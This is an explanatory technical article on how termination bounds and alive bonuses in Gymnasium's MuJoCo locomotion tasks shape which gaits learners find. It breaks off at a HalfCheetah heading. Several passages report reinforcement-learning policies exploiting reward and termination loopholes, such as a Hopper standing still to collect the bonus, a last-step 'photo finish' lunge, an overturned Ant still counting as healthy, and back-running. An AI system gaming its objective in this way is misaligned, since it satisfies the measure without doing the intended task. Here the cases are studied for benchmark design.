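# Healthy-state termination bounds in MuJoCo locomotion tasks and the gaits they exclude

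## The six simulated bodies and how their episodes end

Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid are six simulated robots on which researchers test reinforcement learning algorithms, programs that learn to control something by trial and error. Each robot's task is to move forward as fast as possible. The simulation runs in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch things. DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in October 2021 and open-sourced it in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The standard versions of the six tasks come with the software library Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gymnasium* as the updated and maintained version of OpenAI Gym.

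In four of the tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), an episode ends early if the robot's torso height, tilt or another state value leaves a set range, usually because the robot has fallen. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such rule. All six tasks reward forward speed. The four with an ending rule also give a fixed bonus for each step the robot stays within those ranges, but no other reward term favours an upright posture. How much of "walk upright" therefore comes from the ending rule rather than the reward?

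### The bodies

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) included early versions of all six bodies in a set of 31 control tasks. Gymnasium now has a v5 of each, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* for version 1.3.0 (April 2026) list no changes to them. The foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Swimmer*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages describe the v5 bodies joint by joint.

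Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top. Its four parts (torso, thigh, lower leg and foot) are joined by three hinges, each with a motor. Walker2d adds a second leg, which makes seven parts and six motors. HalfCheetah has a long torso with a rigidly attached head, one back leg and one front leg, and six motors in the legs. These three bodies are planar, so the torso can only move forward or backward, move up or down, and pitch, which means the robot can land on its face or back but not on its side.

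Swimmer is a chain of three links connected by two motorized joints, suspended in a two-dimensional pool of viscous fluid. It moves by bending against the fluid's drag. Its motion is also planar, but in the plane of the pool, and its state includes no height.

Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions and can tip over in any direction. Ant has a torso and four legs, with two motors per leg. It stands 75 cm tall and weighs a little over 900 grams. Humanoid has a torso, two arms, two legs and 17 motors, and starts with its torso about 1.4 m off the ground.

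### Reward, return and value

An episode is one run of the simulation, from a starting pose (plus a small random disturbance) until it ends or a time limit cuts it off. It proceeds in steps. On each step the policy, usually a neural network, takes in a list of numbers that describe the robot's state and puts out a torque for each motor. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and gives back the new state and a reward. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward over the whole episode. The sum of those rewards is the return. Most algorithms train on a discounted return, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

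return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, which Duan and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A hundred steps last 0.8 seconds in Hopper and 5 seconds in Ant, so the same discount factor covers quite different lengths of simulated time. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onward. If a robot could collect 3 per step forever, its state would have a value of 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. Scores are often undiscounted. Duan and colleagues, for example, trained on discounted rewards but ranked the algorithms by undiscounted return.

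The per-step reward has nearly the same form in all six tasks:

reward = forward velocity − control cost + alive bonus

Forward velocity is how far a reference point on the robot moved to the right during the step, divided by the step's duration. The reference point is the torso for Hopper and Ant, the front tip for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and the centre of mass for Humanoid, whose velocity term also has a weight of 1.25. The control cost is the sum of the squared motor commands, multiplied by a weight. Only the four tasks with an ending rule have an alive bonus, a constant added for every step that leaves the robot in a healthy state, meaning inside all the set bounds. Ant and Humanoid also subtract a contact cost, which grows with the external forces on the body.

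The weights differ a good deal between tasks. The largest possible control cost in the table is for a step with every motor at its limit.

| Body | Motors | Simulated time per step | Full episode (1,000 steps) | Alive bonus per step | Largest control cost per step | Can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 0.008 s | 8 s | 1 | 0.003 | yes |
| Walker2d | 6 | 0.008 s | 8 s | 1 | 0.006 | yes |
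| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.05 s | 50 s | none | 0.6 | no |
| Swimmer | 2 | 0.04 s | 40 s | none | 0.0002 | no |
| Ant | 8 | 0.05 s | 50 s | 1 | 4 | yes |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.015 s | 15 s | 5 | 0.27 | yes |

For Hopper and Walker2d, the control cost is close to zero, so the reward per step is effectively speed plus an alive bonus of one. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper. The alive bonus can supply 1,000 of that over a full episode, and the other 2,800 corresponds to an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second. For Humanoid, the bonus dominates. Standing still for a whole episode earns about 5,000, and walking at one metre per second adds only 1,250. These sizes are design choices that differ between versions of the tasks. In the benchmark of Duan and colleagues, the bonus was 1 for Hopper, 0.2 for the humanoids and 0.05 for Ant, and Walker had none.

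The reward formula has no term for the torso's height or lean, or for which limbs touch the ground and in what order. A Walker2d that strides and one that shuffles along on one bent leg earn the same reward if they move at the same speed with the same motor effort and both stay healthy. Only the alive bonus depends on posture by design, and only through the healthy bounds, so each step earns either the full bonus or none of it.

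The robot can collect the alive bonus without moving. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained a Hopper policy without discounting and found that it actively stayed in place and accumulated the bonus.

Designers can include posture in the reward. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) uses variants of these tasks in which Hopper's reward has one term for height and another that shrinks as the torso tilts, while Ant and Humanoid get terms for height, uprightness and heading. These variants still end the episode when the body is too low or too high.

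### Termination and truncation

An episode can end by termination or truncation. The environment signals termination based on the robot's state. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*, a wrapper around the environment counts the steps and uses a separate signal for truncation when the episode reaches its limit. The default limit for these tasks is 1,000 steps.

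The difference matters because a learner counts all future reward as zero after a termination but not after a truncation. Towers and colleagues explain that, in the formal theory, termination amounts to entering an absorbing state, which gives zero reward and which the robot can never leave. After a truncation, the robot could have carried on, so the learner uses its own estimate of the future reward. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car about to crash just beyond the line loses no reward for the crash, whereas if it is a truncation, the driver has to arrive in a state from which the race could continue.

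Many algorithms learn values by moving their current estimate for a state toward a target that they compute from the step just taken. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tutorial gives the target as

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × estimated value of the next state

where "terminated" is 1 if the step ended in a termination and 0 otherwise, truncations included.

A Hopper moving at a steady 2 metres per second earns 3 per step, 2 for speed and 1 for being healthy, ignoring the tiny control cost. With γ = 0.99, a well-trained learner estimates its value at 300. If the time limit cuts the episode off mid-stride, the learner's target is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. The estimate doesn't change, which is correct because that stride was no different from the others. If the step instead takes the torso below its permitted height, the Hopper loses the alive bonus and the episode terminates,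 so the target is just the step's reward of 2. That target is 298 lower than in the time-limit case, although the step's own reward is only 1 lower and no reward is negative.

Code that confuses the two endings treats a healthy stride at the time limit as a fall. This was a common error. Versions of OpenAI Gym before 0.26 marked both endings with a single flag, "done", which many programmers read as termination. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a widely used learning algorithm) handled the distinction correctly.

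The error harms training because the policy's inputs don't include the remaining time. The same stride usually gets a target of 300 but gets a target of 3 when the episode reaches the time limit, and the estimate settles in between. Pardo and colleagues saw training on Walker2d and Humanoid level off in a way that fits this explanation. As a policy improves, it falls less and reaches the time limit more often, so the contradictory targets become more frequent.

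In one experiment, Hopper's time limit was treated as a genuine ending. Episodes lasted 300 steps, the policy received the remaining time as an extra input, and the learner counted all reward after step 300 as zero. The robot learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward at the last moment, a "photo finish" that gains some distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued. In another experiment, the policy did not receive the remaining time, and the learner estimated the value of continuing beyond each cut-off. A policy trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps then kept hopping for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time. Both experiments used the same body and the same per-step reward. Changing what the learner assumed about the time after the last step, together with the clock input, was enough to change how the robot moved.

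Ending an episode on a bad posture is also common outside these six tasks. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to cross rough terrain, terminates an episode when the contact force on the torso exceeds 1 newton, when the base tilts more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), or when the robot's root height drops below 0.5 m. The stated purpose of the contact rule is to penalise falls.

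HalfCheetah and Swimmer episodes end only by truncation. If a HalfCheetah lands on its back at step 50, the episode continues for another 950 steps with the same reward formula, whether or not it gets back up. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of recovery from dangerous states, defines a fall as a termination in an unhealthy state. The standard HalfCheetah cannot fall by that definition, so the study had to add its own termination rule to count HalfCheetah falls.

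## The health check, step by step

The health check runs once per step, just after the physics update. Hopper has the longest check of the four bodies. The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* reprints the Hopper-v3 code from OpenAI Gym and the output of one real step, which can serve as a worked example.

### One step of Hopper

At the start of the episode, the Hopper's torso is 1.249 m above the ground and leans by less than 0.004 radians (about 0.2 degrees). The action applies full torque to the foot motor and none to the other two motors.

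1. The code notes the torso's horizontal position and passes the action to MuJoCo, which advances the simulation by four substeps of 0.002 seconds.
2. The code reads the horizontal position again and divides the change by 0.008 seconds. The forward velocity comes out at −0.0099 metres per second, so the Hopper has drifted back very slightly.
3. The code tests the new state against the healthy bounds.
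4. It adds up the reward: −0.0099 for velocity, plus 1 for being healthy, minus 0.001 for the motor command, which makes 0.9891.
5. It returns the new observation, the reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended, which is false here.

MuJoCo's state for Hopper consists of 12 numbers: the horizontal position, the height, the torso angle, the three joint angles, and the velocity of each of these six. The Hopper is healthy if all of the following hold:

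height > 0.7

−0.2 < torso angle < 0.2

−100 < s < 100 for every number s in the state except the horizontal position and the height

The Hopper in the example passes easily. Its height is 1.2486 m and its torso angle is −0.0038 radians. The largest of the ten numbers in the last test is the foot's angular velocity, at 1.45 radians per second.

The check uses only the state at the end of each step, so a single reading outside the bounds ends the episode, even if the Hopper was about to recover. If the Hopper's torso dips below 0.7 m and comes back up within one 0.008-second step, the episode continues. The check runs 125 times per simulated second in Hopper and Walker2d, about 67 times in Humanoid and 20 times in Ant.

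### The default bounds

The defaults in the table come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page and its *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages.

| Body | Starting height | Healthy height | Healthy torso angle | Test on other state values | Value exactly on a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.25 m | above 0.7 m | within ±0.2 rad (11.5°) | joint angles and all velocities within ±100 | unhealthy |
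| Walker2d | 1.25 m | 0.8 to 2.0 m | within ±1.0 rad (57°) | none | unhealthy |
| Ant | 0.75 m | 0.2 to 1.0 m | no test | every value finite | healthy |
| Humanoid | 1.4 m | 1.0 to 2.0 m | no test | none | healthy, according to the documentation |

"Height" here means the height of a reference point on the torso, not the head. In Hopper's model file, the torso is a rod that extends from 1.05 m to 1.45 m in the starting pose, with the reference point in the middle. Walker2d has the same torso.

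Humanoid becomes unhealthy when its torso sinks to 71% of its starting height, Walker2d at 64%, Hopper at 56% and Ant at 27%. Walker2d can lean five times as far as Hopper before becoming unhealthy. Hopper is the only one of the four with no upper limit on height.

The last column of the table matters very little in practice, because a simulated height almost never lands on exactly 0.8 or 1.0. The code for Hopper and the older code for Walker2d use strict inequalities, so a value exactly at a limit is unhealthy. For Ant, such a value is healthy, both in the Farama Foundation's description and in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, a separate reinforcement learning library's version of the task. Humanoid's documentation describes a closed interval, which includes its endpoints. Earlier editions of the Hopper and Walker2D pages used the same wording even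 though the code used strict inequalities, so the Humanoid wording may be wrong too.

### The tests that have nothing to do with posture

In practice, Hopper's ±100 test constrains only velocities, because other limits keep the angles far below 100 radians. The model file restricts the thigh and lower-leg joints to a range of 150 degrees, or about 2.6 radians, and the foot to 45 degrees either way. A separate check already limits the torso angle to ±0.2 radians. The ±100 test therefore limits the torso's movement to 100 metres per second, and the rotation of the torso and joints to 100 radians per second, or about 16 full turns per second.

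The Farama Foundation's documentation doesn't explain the test, but it is presumably meant to catch simulations that have become numerically unstable. A physics engine moves bodies in small discrete steps. If two bodies overlap too deeply, or a force is too large for the step size, the engine's correction can overshoot and require an even larger one on the next step. Velocities then grow until they reach infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity).

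A blow-up can also produce a very large reward. A Hopper torso that jumps 0.8 m in a single step has a forward velocity of 100 metres per second and receives a forward reward of about 100, as much as it would get from 50 ordinary steps at 2 metres per second. The robot keeps that reward, but the health check ends the episode before it can collect more.

This test uses the raw velocities, whereas the policy's input clips them to ±10. A Hopper policy therefore receives the same value for a joint turning at 15 radians per second as for one turning at 95, although the second is close to ending the episode.

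Ant's finite-value test is looser. It fails only if some number in the state is infinite or NaN, so even a very large finite velocity passes. Walker2d and Humanoid have neither test. Their height limits still give some protection, because comparisons with NaN are false in Python, so a NaN height counts as unhealthy.

Small changes to these tests can have odd effects. The Hopper in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* applies the ±100 limit to the whole state, including the horizontal position. A Hopper moving at 2 metres per second covers 100 m in 50 seconds, or 6,250 steps, and then counts as unhealthy. At that speed, it can't reach the limit within the default 1,000 steps. But the limit would have ended a run like the one by Pardo and colleagues, in which a Hopper kept going for a million steps.

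### Where the numbers come from

The bounds date back at least to rllab, the software that Duan and colleagues released with their 2016 benchmark. Its Hopper, Walker and Ant had the same height and torso-angle limits as today's versions. Its two humanoids counted as healthy at heights between 0.8 and 2.0 m, so their lower limit was 0.2 m below the current one, but they were different models, with 10 and 28 motorized joints instead of 17.

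Gym's MuJoCo tasks also date from 2016, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, and John Schulman, one of Duan's co-authors, was at OpenAI at the time. The two sets of bounds therefore probably have a common source. The bounds may be older than both projects, since the robot models date from around 2012.

The rewards around the bounds did change. Because rllab's Walker had no alive bonus, its bounds affected learning only by ending episodes.

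Duan and colleagues list the limits without explaining any of them, and the Farama Foundation's pages for the four bodies don't explain them either. Hopper's limit of 0.2 radians is also the limit Duan and colleagues set for cart-pole balancing, a classic task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. It is unclear whether Hopper's limit was borrowed from that task.

The nearest thing to guidance is a remark in the v5 announcement, which advises users who load their own robot to set the height range according to the robot's height. It gives three examples with models of real robots:

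- ANYmal B, a quadruped: 0.48 to 0.68 m
- Go1, a smaller quadruped: 0.195 to 0.75 m
- OP3, a small humanoid: 0.275 to 0.5 m

The Go1's range is almost three times as wide as ANYmal B's, although the robot is smaller. Someone seems to have chosen these ranges by hand because they worked, and the original bounds were probably chosen the same way. With Humanoid's default range of 1.0 to 2.0 m, an OP3 standing normally would count as unhealthy after its first step.

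None of this is a problem for a benchmark in which everyone uses the same numbers, but it matters more when researchers treat termination as a measurement. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) had trained policies take over from one another mid-episode and counted a failure whenever the environment then terminated. It left out HalfCheetah because that environment never terminates. Depending on the algorithms, average failure rates ranged from 34% to 96% for Humanoid, but only 2% to 10% for Ant.

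Lan and colleagues attribute Ant's low rates to its four legs, which make it easier to keep from falling. The legs are surely part of the reason, but some of the gap could also come from the bounds. Ant's torso can sink by about three-quarters of its starting height before the check counts a failure, while Humanoid's can sink by less than a third.

### Errors in the documentation

Several descriptions of the bounds are wrong, and some state the opposite of what the code does. In their supplement, Duan and colleagues write that a Hopper episode ends when the forward pitch is *less* than 0.2 radians. Taken literally, this rule would fail an upright Hopper at once and require it to lean by at least 11.5 degrees to continue. This is clearly a misprint, since the same supplement prints the cart-pole inequality correctly.

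The Farama Foundation's early Gym documentation reversed both of Hopper's main tests. It listed an episode as ending when the height was greater than 0.7 m, because the Hopper had hopped too high, or when the angle was below 0.2 radians, because it had fallen. The Hopper starts at 1.25 m with an angle close to zero, so either rule would end every episode on its first step. The Walker2d page in the same documentation gave the correct ranges.

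The errors in later Walker2d documentation are harder to spot. An earlier edition of the Farama Foundation's v5 page lists a test for finite values, which the older Walker2d code doesn't contain and the newer edition of the page doesn't mention. The earlier edition also swaps the two positions at which the torso angle can appear in the policy's input. A reader with the default settings would look up the third number in the input, which is the thigh joint angle, and conclude that the thigh has to stay within 57 degrees. The newer edition corrects the positions.

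### Switching termination off

Since version 3, users have been able to change the bounds through settings such as `healthy_z_range` and to turn off `terminate_when_unhealthy`, which is on by default. With it off, an unhealthy state no longer ends the episode, which runs until the time limit, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation for Hopper-v4. The health check still runs because the alive bonus depends on it.

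How the bonus depends on it changed in version 5. The older Hopper code computes the bonus as

bonus = healthy_reward × (healthy or terminate_when_unhealthy)

where the bracket counts as 1 if either condition is true and as 0 otherwise. With the switch on, the bracket is always 1, whatever the Hopper's posture. So the Hopper receives the bonus even on the step in which it falls. With the switch off, the bracket depends only on whether the Hopper is healthy. Version 5 drops the second condition:

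bonus = healthy_reward × healthy

The Farama Foundation lists the same fix for all four bodies. MushroomRL's Hopper still uses the older rule. Its Ant requires both conditions, which has a side effect when the switch is off. With an alive bonus of 1, each rule gives the following rewards.

| Rule | Healthy step, switch on | Final step of a fall, switch on | Healthy step, switch off | Unhealthy step, switch off |
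|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper before v5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hopper-v5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MushroomRL's Ant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The v5 fix changes the reward only on the final step of episodes that end in termination. The Farama Foundation's change notes describe the old bonus as applying to every step, healthy or not, which is true only with `terminate_when_unhealthy` on. The v4 documentation described the bonus as a reward for healthy steps alone, although the code also added it on the unhealthy step that ended the episode.

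For a Hopper that tips over while moving at 2 metres per second, the reward for the final step is 3 under the old rule and 2 under the new one. For a Humanoid that falls at 1 metre per second, it drops from about 6.25 to 1.25. The relative size of the change depends on the length of the episode. A Humanoid that falls on its 20th step receives 95 in bonuses instead of 100, while one that falls on its 900th receives 4,495 instead of 4,500. Any effect on training should therefore be strongest at the beginning, when the robot falls after a few steps. The v5 announcement credits the fix with faster learning but refers readers to a GitHub discussion for details.

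With the switch off, both Hopper rules give the same bonus. Suppose a Hopper falls on step 50 and never gets up. It collects 49 in bonuses, the same as in v5 with the switch on, but the episode now continues for another 950 steps, in which the Hopper can earn reward for moving forward along the ground. If it instead becomes healthy again from step 200 onward, it collects another 801 in bonuses by the end of the episode.

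In MushroomRL's Ant, turning off the switch also removes the alive bonus, so an experiment comparing the two settings would change both the termination rule and the reward.

The standard versions need the same care, because there are two ways to stop a fall from ending the episode. A user can turn off `terminate_when_unhealthy`, or leave it on and widen the healthy ranges until every posture counts as healthy. A Hopper that lies on the ground for 950 steps receives no alive bonus for those steps under the first option, but a bonus of 950 under the second, the same as if it had been standing.

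## Which postures and gaits the bounds rule out

The healthy bounds limit only a few numbers, and which movements they exclude depends on the robot's shape. Hopper's bounds allow little besides hopping. Ant's lower height limit excludes almost nothing, because its torso is too thick for the center to get that close to the floor. The table follows from the bounds and the models' dimensions. "Ends" means the movement ends the episode, and the test that ends it is in brackets.

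| Movement | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | ends (angle or height) | ends (height or angle) | ends (height) | allowed |
| Sliding on the torso | ends (angle or height) | ends (height or angle) | ends (height) | allowed |
| Somersaulting | ends (angle) | ends (angle) | allowed if the torso stays between 1.0 and 2.0 m | allowed if the torso stays below 1.0 m |
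| Leaning the torso by 45° | ends (angle) | allowed | allowed if the robot bends at the waist | allowed |
| Leaping | no limit | torso may rise 0.75 m above its start | torso may rise 0.6 m | torso may rise 0.25 m |
| Facing sideways or backward | impossible in a planar model | impossible in a planar model | allowed | allowed |

### Hopper and Walker2d

Suppose a Hopper topples like a felled tree, with its leg straight and its foot planted. Its torso starts at 1.25 m, so at a tilt of θ

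height = 1.25 × cos θ

The Hopper's torso reaches its angle limit of 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) at a height of 1.225 m, after sinking only 2.5 cm. With the 0.7 m height limit alone, the Hopper could tip to 56 degrees before the episode ended. In this kind of fall, the angle test therefore always ends the episode first.

The height test matters when the leg folds under an upright torso. Height is measured at the middle of the torso, 0.2 m above the hip, so at the 0.7 m limit the hip is 0.5 m above the ground, slightly less than half its starting height. A Hopper can therefore crouch deeply, and it can leap as high as its motors allow. But it can hardly lean, since the middle of the torso has to stay within 4 cm of the hip horizontally.

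The Hopper's torso also can't touch the floor while the robot is healthy. Even with the torso standing on its end, its reference point would be only about 0.25 m up, which is below the healthy minimum. This rules out sliding on the torso and, because the Hopper has no arms, anything like crawling. A somersault is also ruled out, because the Hopper becomes unhealthy once its torso tilts more than 11.5 degrees.

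Walker2d has the same torso as Hopper, but in a stiff fall its tests trigger in the opposite order. The torso drops to the height limit of 0.8 m at a tilt of 50 degrees, before it reaches the angle limit of 57 degrees. If Walker2d bends at the hips instead, the angle test triggers first. When the legs are straight and the torso leans 57 degrees, the reference point is still 1.16 m up, far above the height limit.

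These limits allow some strange postures. A Walker2d can run with its torso upright, its knees always bent and its hips as low as 0.6 m. It can also lean forward or back until its torso is closer to horizontal than to vertical, provided its hips stay above 0.69 m. It can hop on one leg and trail the other, since neither test involves the feet. The upper limit of 2.0 m is generous, since Walker2d would have to take off straight up at about 3.8 metres per second to exceed it from a standing start.

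### Humanoid

Humanoid's only test is whether its torso height stays within a range, and the lower limit of 1.0 m means that standing on its head, sitting on the floor or crawling on hands and knees ends the episode. In Debian's copy of *humanoid.xml*, a similar model that comes with MuJoCo, the top of the head is 0.28 m from the centre of the torso. A robot with those dimensions standing on its head would have its torso more than 0.7 m below the limit.

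A height limit normally excludes at least one well-documented gait. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, reports that this gait appeared when Batra and colleagues removed the minimum height from a humanoid walking task. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits and sorted them by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that zero was out of reach, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. Without the height limit, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air while its feet hardly ever touched the ground. *AI Finds A Way* describes height limits as a filter that suppresses other working solutions, and this gait seems a fair example of one.

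The height test doesn't constrain which way the robot leans or faces. A Humanoid that falls without bending reaches the 1.0 m limit at a tilt of 44 degrees, whether it falls forward, backward or sideways. It can lean further by bending at the waist, because tilting the torso to horizontal lowers it by at most its distance from the waist joints, which is well within the 0.4 m margin. A Humanoid could therefore walk on straight legs with its torso parallel to the ground and still count as healthy at every step.

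The reward doesn't depend on heading either, because the Farama Foundation's formula counts only movement along one fixed axis. A Humanoid that runs along that axis facing sideways or backward therefore earns as much as one facing forward, if speed and effort are the same. It can also spin as it runs, and the only direct penalty is for any extra motor effort and contact force.

Even a somersault can stay within the bounds. In the air, the robot rotates around its centre of mass, which is a distance d below the torso's reference point when the robot stands upright. Halfway through, if the body stays stiff, the reference point is d below the centre of mass. To keep the torso above 1.0 m at that moment, the centre of mass has to be 2d − 0.4 m higher than when standing. If d is 0.3 m, that is a rise of 0.2 m. A jump of that height lasts only 0.4 seconds, so the robot would have to spin very fast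 to land on its feet, and it may not be physically able to.

### Ant

Ant's lower height limit, which is meant to detect falls, almost certainly never does. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, point out that the limit of 0.2 m is smaller than the 0.25 m radius of Ant's spherical torso. The tutorial for MuJoCo Blueprints, a library for building models, uses the same radius in its version of the ant. A sphere resting on a flat floor has its centre one radius above the floor, whichever side is down. An Ant lying on its belly or its back therefore has a torso height of 0.25 m and counts as healthy.

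To fail the test, the torso would have to sink 5 cm into the floor. MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, so bodies sink in a little, but probably not that far. Qiu and colleagues found the same problem with other simulated robots, which had spherical torsos with a radius of 0.1 m. For 25 of these robots, the episode would end only if the torso sank 4 cm into the floor, which never happened, even when the robots moved at random, dropped to the floor or landed upside down. For another three robots, 1 cm was enough, and the deepest any of them sank was about 1.5 cm.

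An overturned Ant also keeps getting the alive bonus. If it flips on step 50 and then stops using its motors, it gets a bonus of 1 for each of the remaining 950 steps. By default, the contact cost takes away at most about 0.04 per step, because it is 0.0005 times the sum of the squares of 78 force values, which the code clips to between −1 and 1. An Ant walking at 1 metre per second gets 2 per step before motor and contact costs, about twice as much as one lying on its back.

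Apart from numerical errors, an Ant can end an episode early only by bouncing too high. The upper limit of 1.0 m is 0.25 m above the starting height, and a vertical take-off at 2.2 m/s is enough to reach it. If a trained Ant walks on its legs with its torso off the floor, the lower bound can't be the reason, so walking must be faster or take less effort for that body.

So if the relay experiment by Lan and colleagues used the default bounds, the few Ant failures were almost certainly jumps above 1.0 m or numerical errors, and an Ant that rolled onto its back and stayed there counted as a success. Their appendix lists an angle range among Ant's tests, but the Farama Foundation lists no such test, and Ant's state stores the torso's orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, rather than as a single angle.

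*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) adds its own rule for overturned Ants in AntMaze, a task in which the robot must navigate a maze. According to the paper, an ant that flips over can't recover, which makes the rest of the episode useless. The algorithm therefore marks a state as dead if the torso is below 0.2 m or if the torso's own "up" direction points downward, even if the ant reaches its goal on the same step. Assuming the maze robot has the standard torso, only the second condition can detect a flip.

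*Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020) used a version of Ant with weaker motors and subtracted 300 from the reward when the robot flipped over. In each 200-step episode, the robot could earn at most 1 per step for staying close to the centre, plus a reward for completing goals. The penalty for one flip was therefore larger than the total reward available for staying close to the centre.

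A simpler fix is to raise the lower limit. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) and *SafeExplorer* both set it to 0.3 m, and the Ant variant in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* ends an episode below 0.27 m. All three values are just above 0.25 m, probably deliberately. The change matters a great deal in the first of these papers, where one agent's only reward is 1 for each step it survives, so with the default limit it could get a perfect score by lying on its back.

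Raising the limit still doesn't make the test sensitive to orientation. An upside-down Ant that propped its torso up on its legs, with the centre at 0.35 m, would pass all three versions. It is unclear whether Ant's joints allow this. But Dharna and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that found a way for a six-legged robot to move quickly upside down, without its feet touching the ground, so such gaits are possible for some many-legged bodies. *SafeExplorer* measures Ant's tilt, but only to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over, and a tilted Ant counts as fallen only when its height leaves the range.

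### Odd gaits that satisfy an ending rule

Strange gaits also appear when an ending rule works as intended. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained a planar walker, a quadruped and a humanoid to cross obstacle courses. Their humanoid had 21 motorized joints, four more than Gymnasium's. They tried two ending rules for it: one ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 m of the feet, and the other when it came within 1.1 m of the ground. If the first rule measures distance in a straight line rather than vertically, a humanoid lying flat with its legs stretched out would pass it but fail the second.

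The humanoid's reward had no term for an upright posture. It consisted mainly of forward speed, usually capped at 4 metres per second, with small deductions for speed, sideways drift and motor effort. The bonus for not falling was only 0.02 per step, so most of the incentive to stay up came from the termination rule.

Heess and colleagues report that the humanoid was prone to "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Some runs learned more slowly or scored lower in the end, which suggests that they had got stuck on a poor solution. Others moved differently but did about equally well, so the reward and the termination rule together evidently did not single out one gait. Heess and colleagues also obtained good-looking gaits on every terrain, so the odd ones were not inevitable.

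The other two bodies showed much less variety. Both had reward terms for posture, but this is weak evidence that such terms produce normal gaits. Heess and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humanoid's larger number of joints, which gives it more ways to exploit gaps in the task. The quadruped's posture term was also tiny. It received 0.05 per step when upright and −0.05 when upside down, a difference equal to the reward for moving 0.1 metres per second faster. The walker lost much more, 10 per step, if its torso was less than 0.3 m above its feet. This equalled the reward it received for moving at 1 metre per second.

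*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deliberately searched for unusual gaits, unlike the work of Heess and colleagues. It used the algorithm that later produced the hip-gliding humanoid. The algorithm tries to find a fast gait for each cell of a grid whose axes are the shares of time the left and right feet touch the ground. In one of the gaits it found, the humanoid jumps forward with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%, so both feet are in the air at least 48% of the time.

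The best gait in the grid scored as well as one trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that only maximizes reward, so searching for variety did not lower the top score. The other gaits in the grid were not necessarily as good, but a learner that reports only its best policy gives a poor idea of how many other gaits the task allows.

*Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) trained the Ant from PyBullet, a different physics engine, to walk toward goals in eight directions. This version ends the episode when the torso touches the ground, so it doesn't have the loophole in Gymnasium's Ant. The robot tended to walk with one leg pointing ahead, one behind and one on each side. When the goal lay between two legs, it first turned until a leg pointed at the goal. The study required the robot to walk in all eight directions without turning, which no limit on height or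 torso contact could enforce, so it added a rule that ended the episode if the orientation changed by more than 25 degrees.

### What a height test can detect

A lower height limit keeps the torso off the floor only if it is above the maximum height the reference point can have while the torso touches the floor. The limit is above that height by about 0.45 m for Hopper, about 0.55 m for Walker2d, and even more for Humanoid. Ant's limit is 5 cm too low. This check takes a minute with the model file open and would be worth doing for any new robot.

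A height limit that passes this check still can't distinguish an upright torso from an inverted one at the same height, but a tilt test can. If an Ant walked upside down with its torso well clear of the floor, only the tilt test would end the episode. The height limit did exclude the hip-gliding humanoid, because a humanoid sliding on its hips has its torso far too low. A rule against torso contact would not have stopped this gait, since the torso stayed off the ground, and neither would a tilt test if the torso was upright.

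Some newer tasks test both height and tilt. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which simulates animal bodies, includes a running task that ends if the torso drops below 3 cm or tilts more than 60 degrees from vertical in any direction. If the height limit were scaled to the robot, these tests would catch an overturned Ant, but not a Humanoid that runs sideways or a Walker2d that hops on one leg. In both of those gaits, the torso can stay as high and upright as in a normal walk. To exclude them, a designer has to measure something else, such as heading or foot contact.

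## Why HalfCheetah can run on its back and Swimmer has no back to run on

HalfCheetah has no height or tilt test, so if it flips over, it keeps earning reward as long as it moves forward. Some trained policies flip the cheetah onto its back and push it along with its legs in the air, a gait called back-running. Swimmer's episodes never end early either, in its case because it has no way to fall.

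### What a fall costs a HalfCheetah

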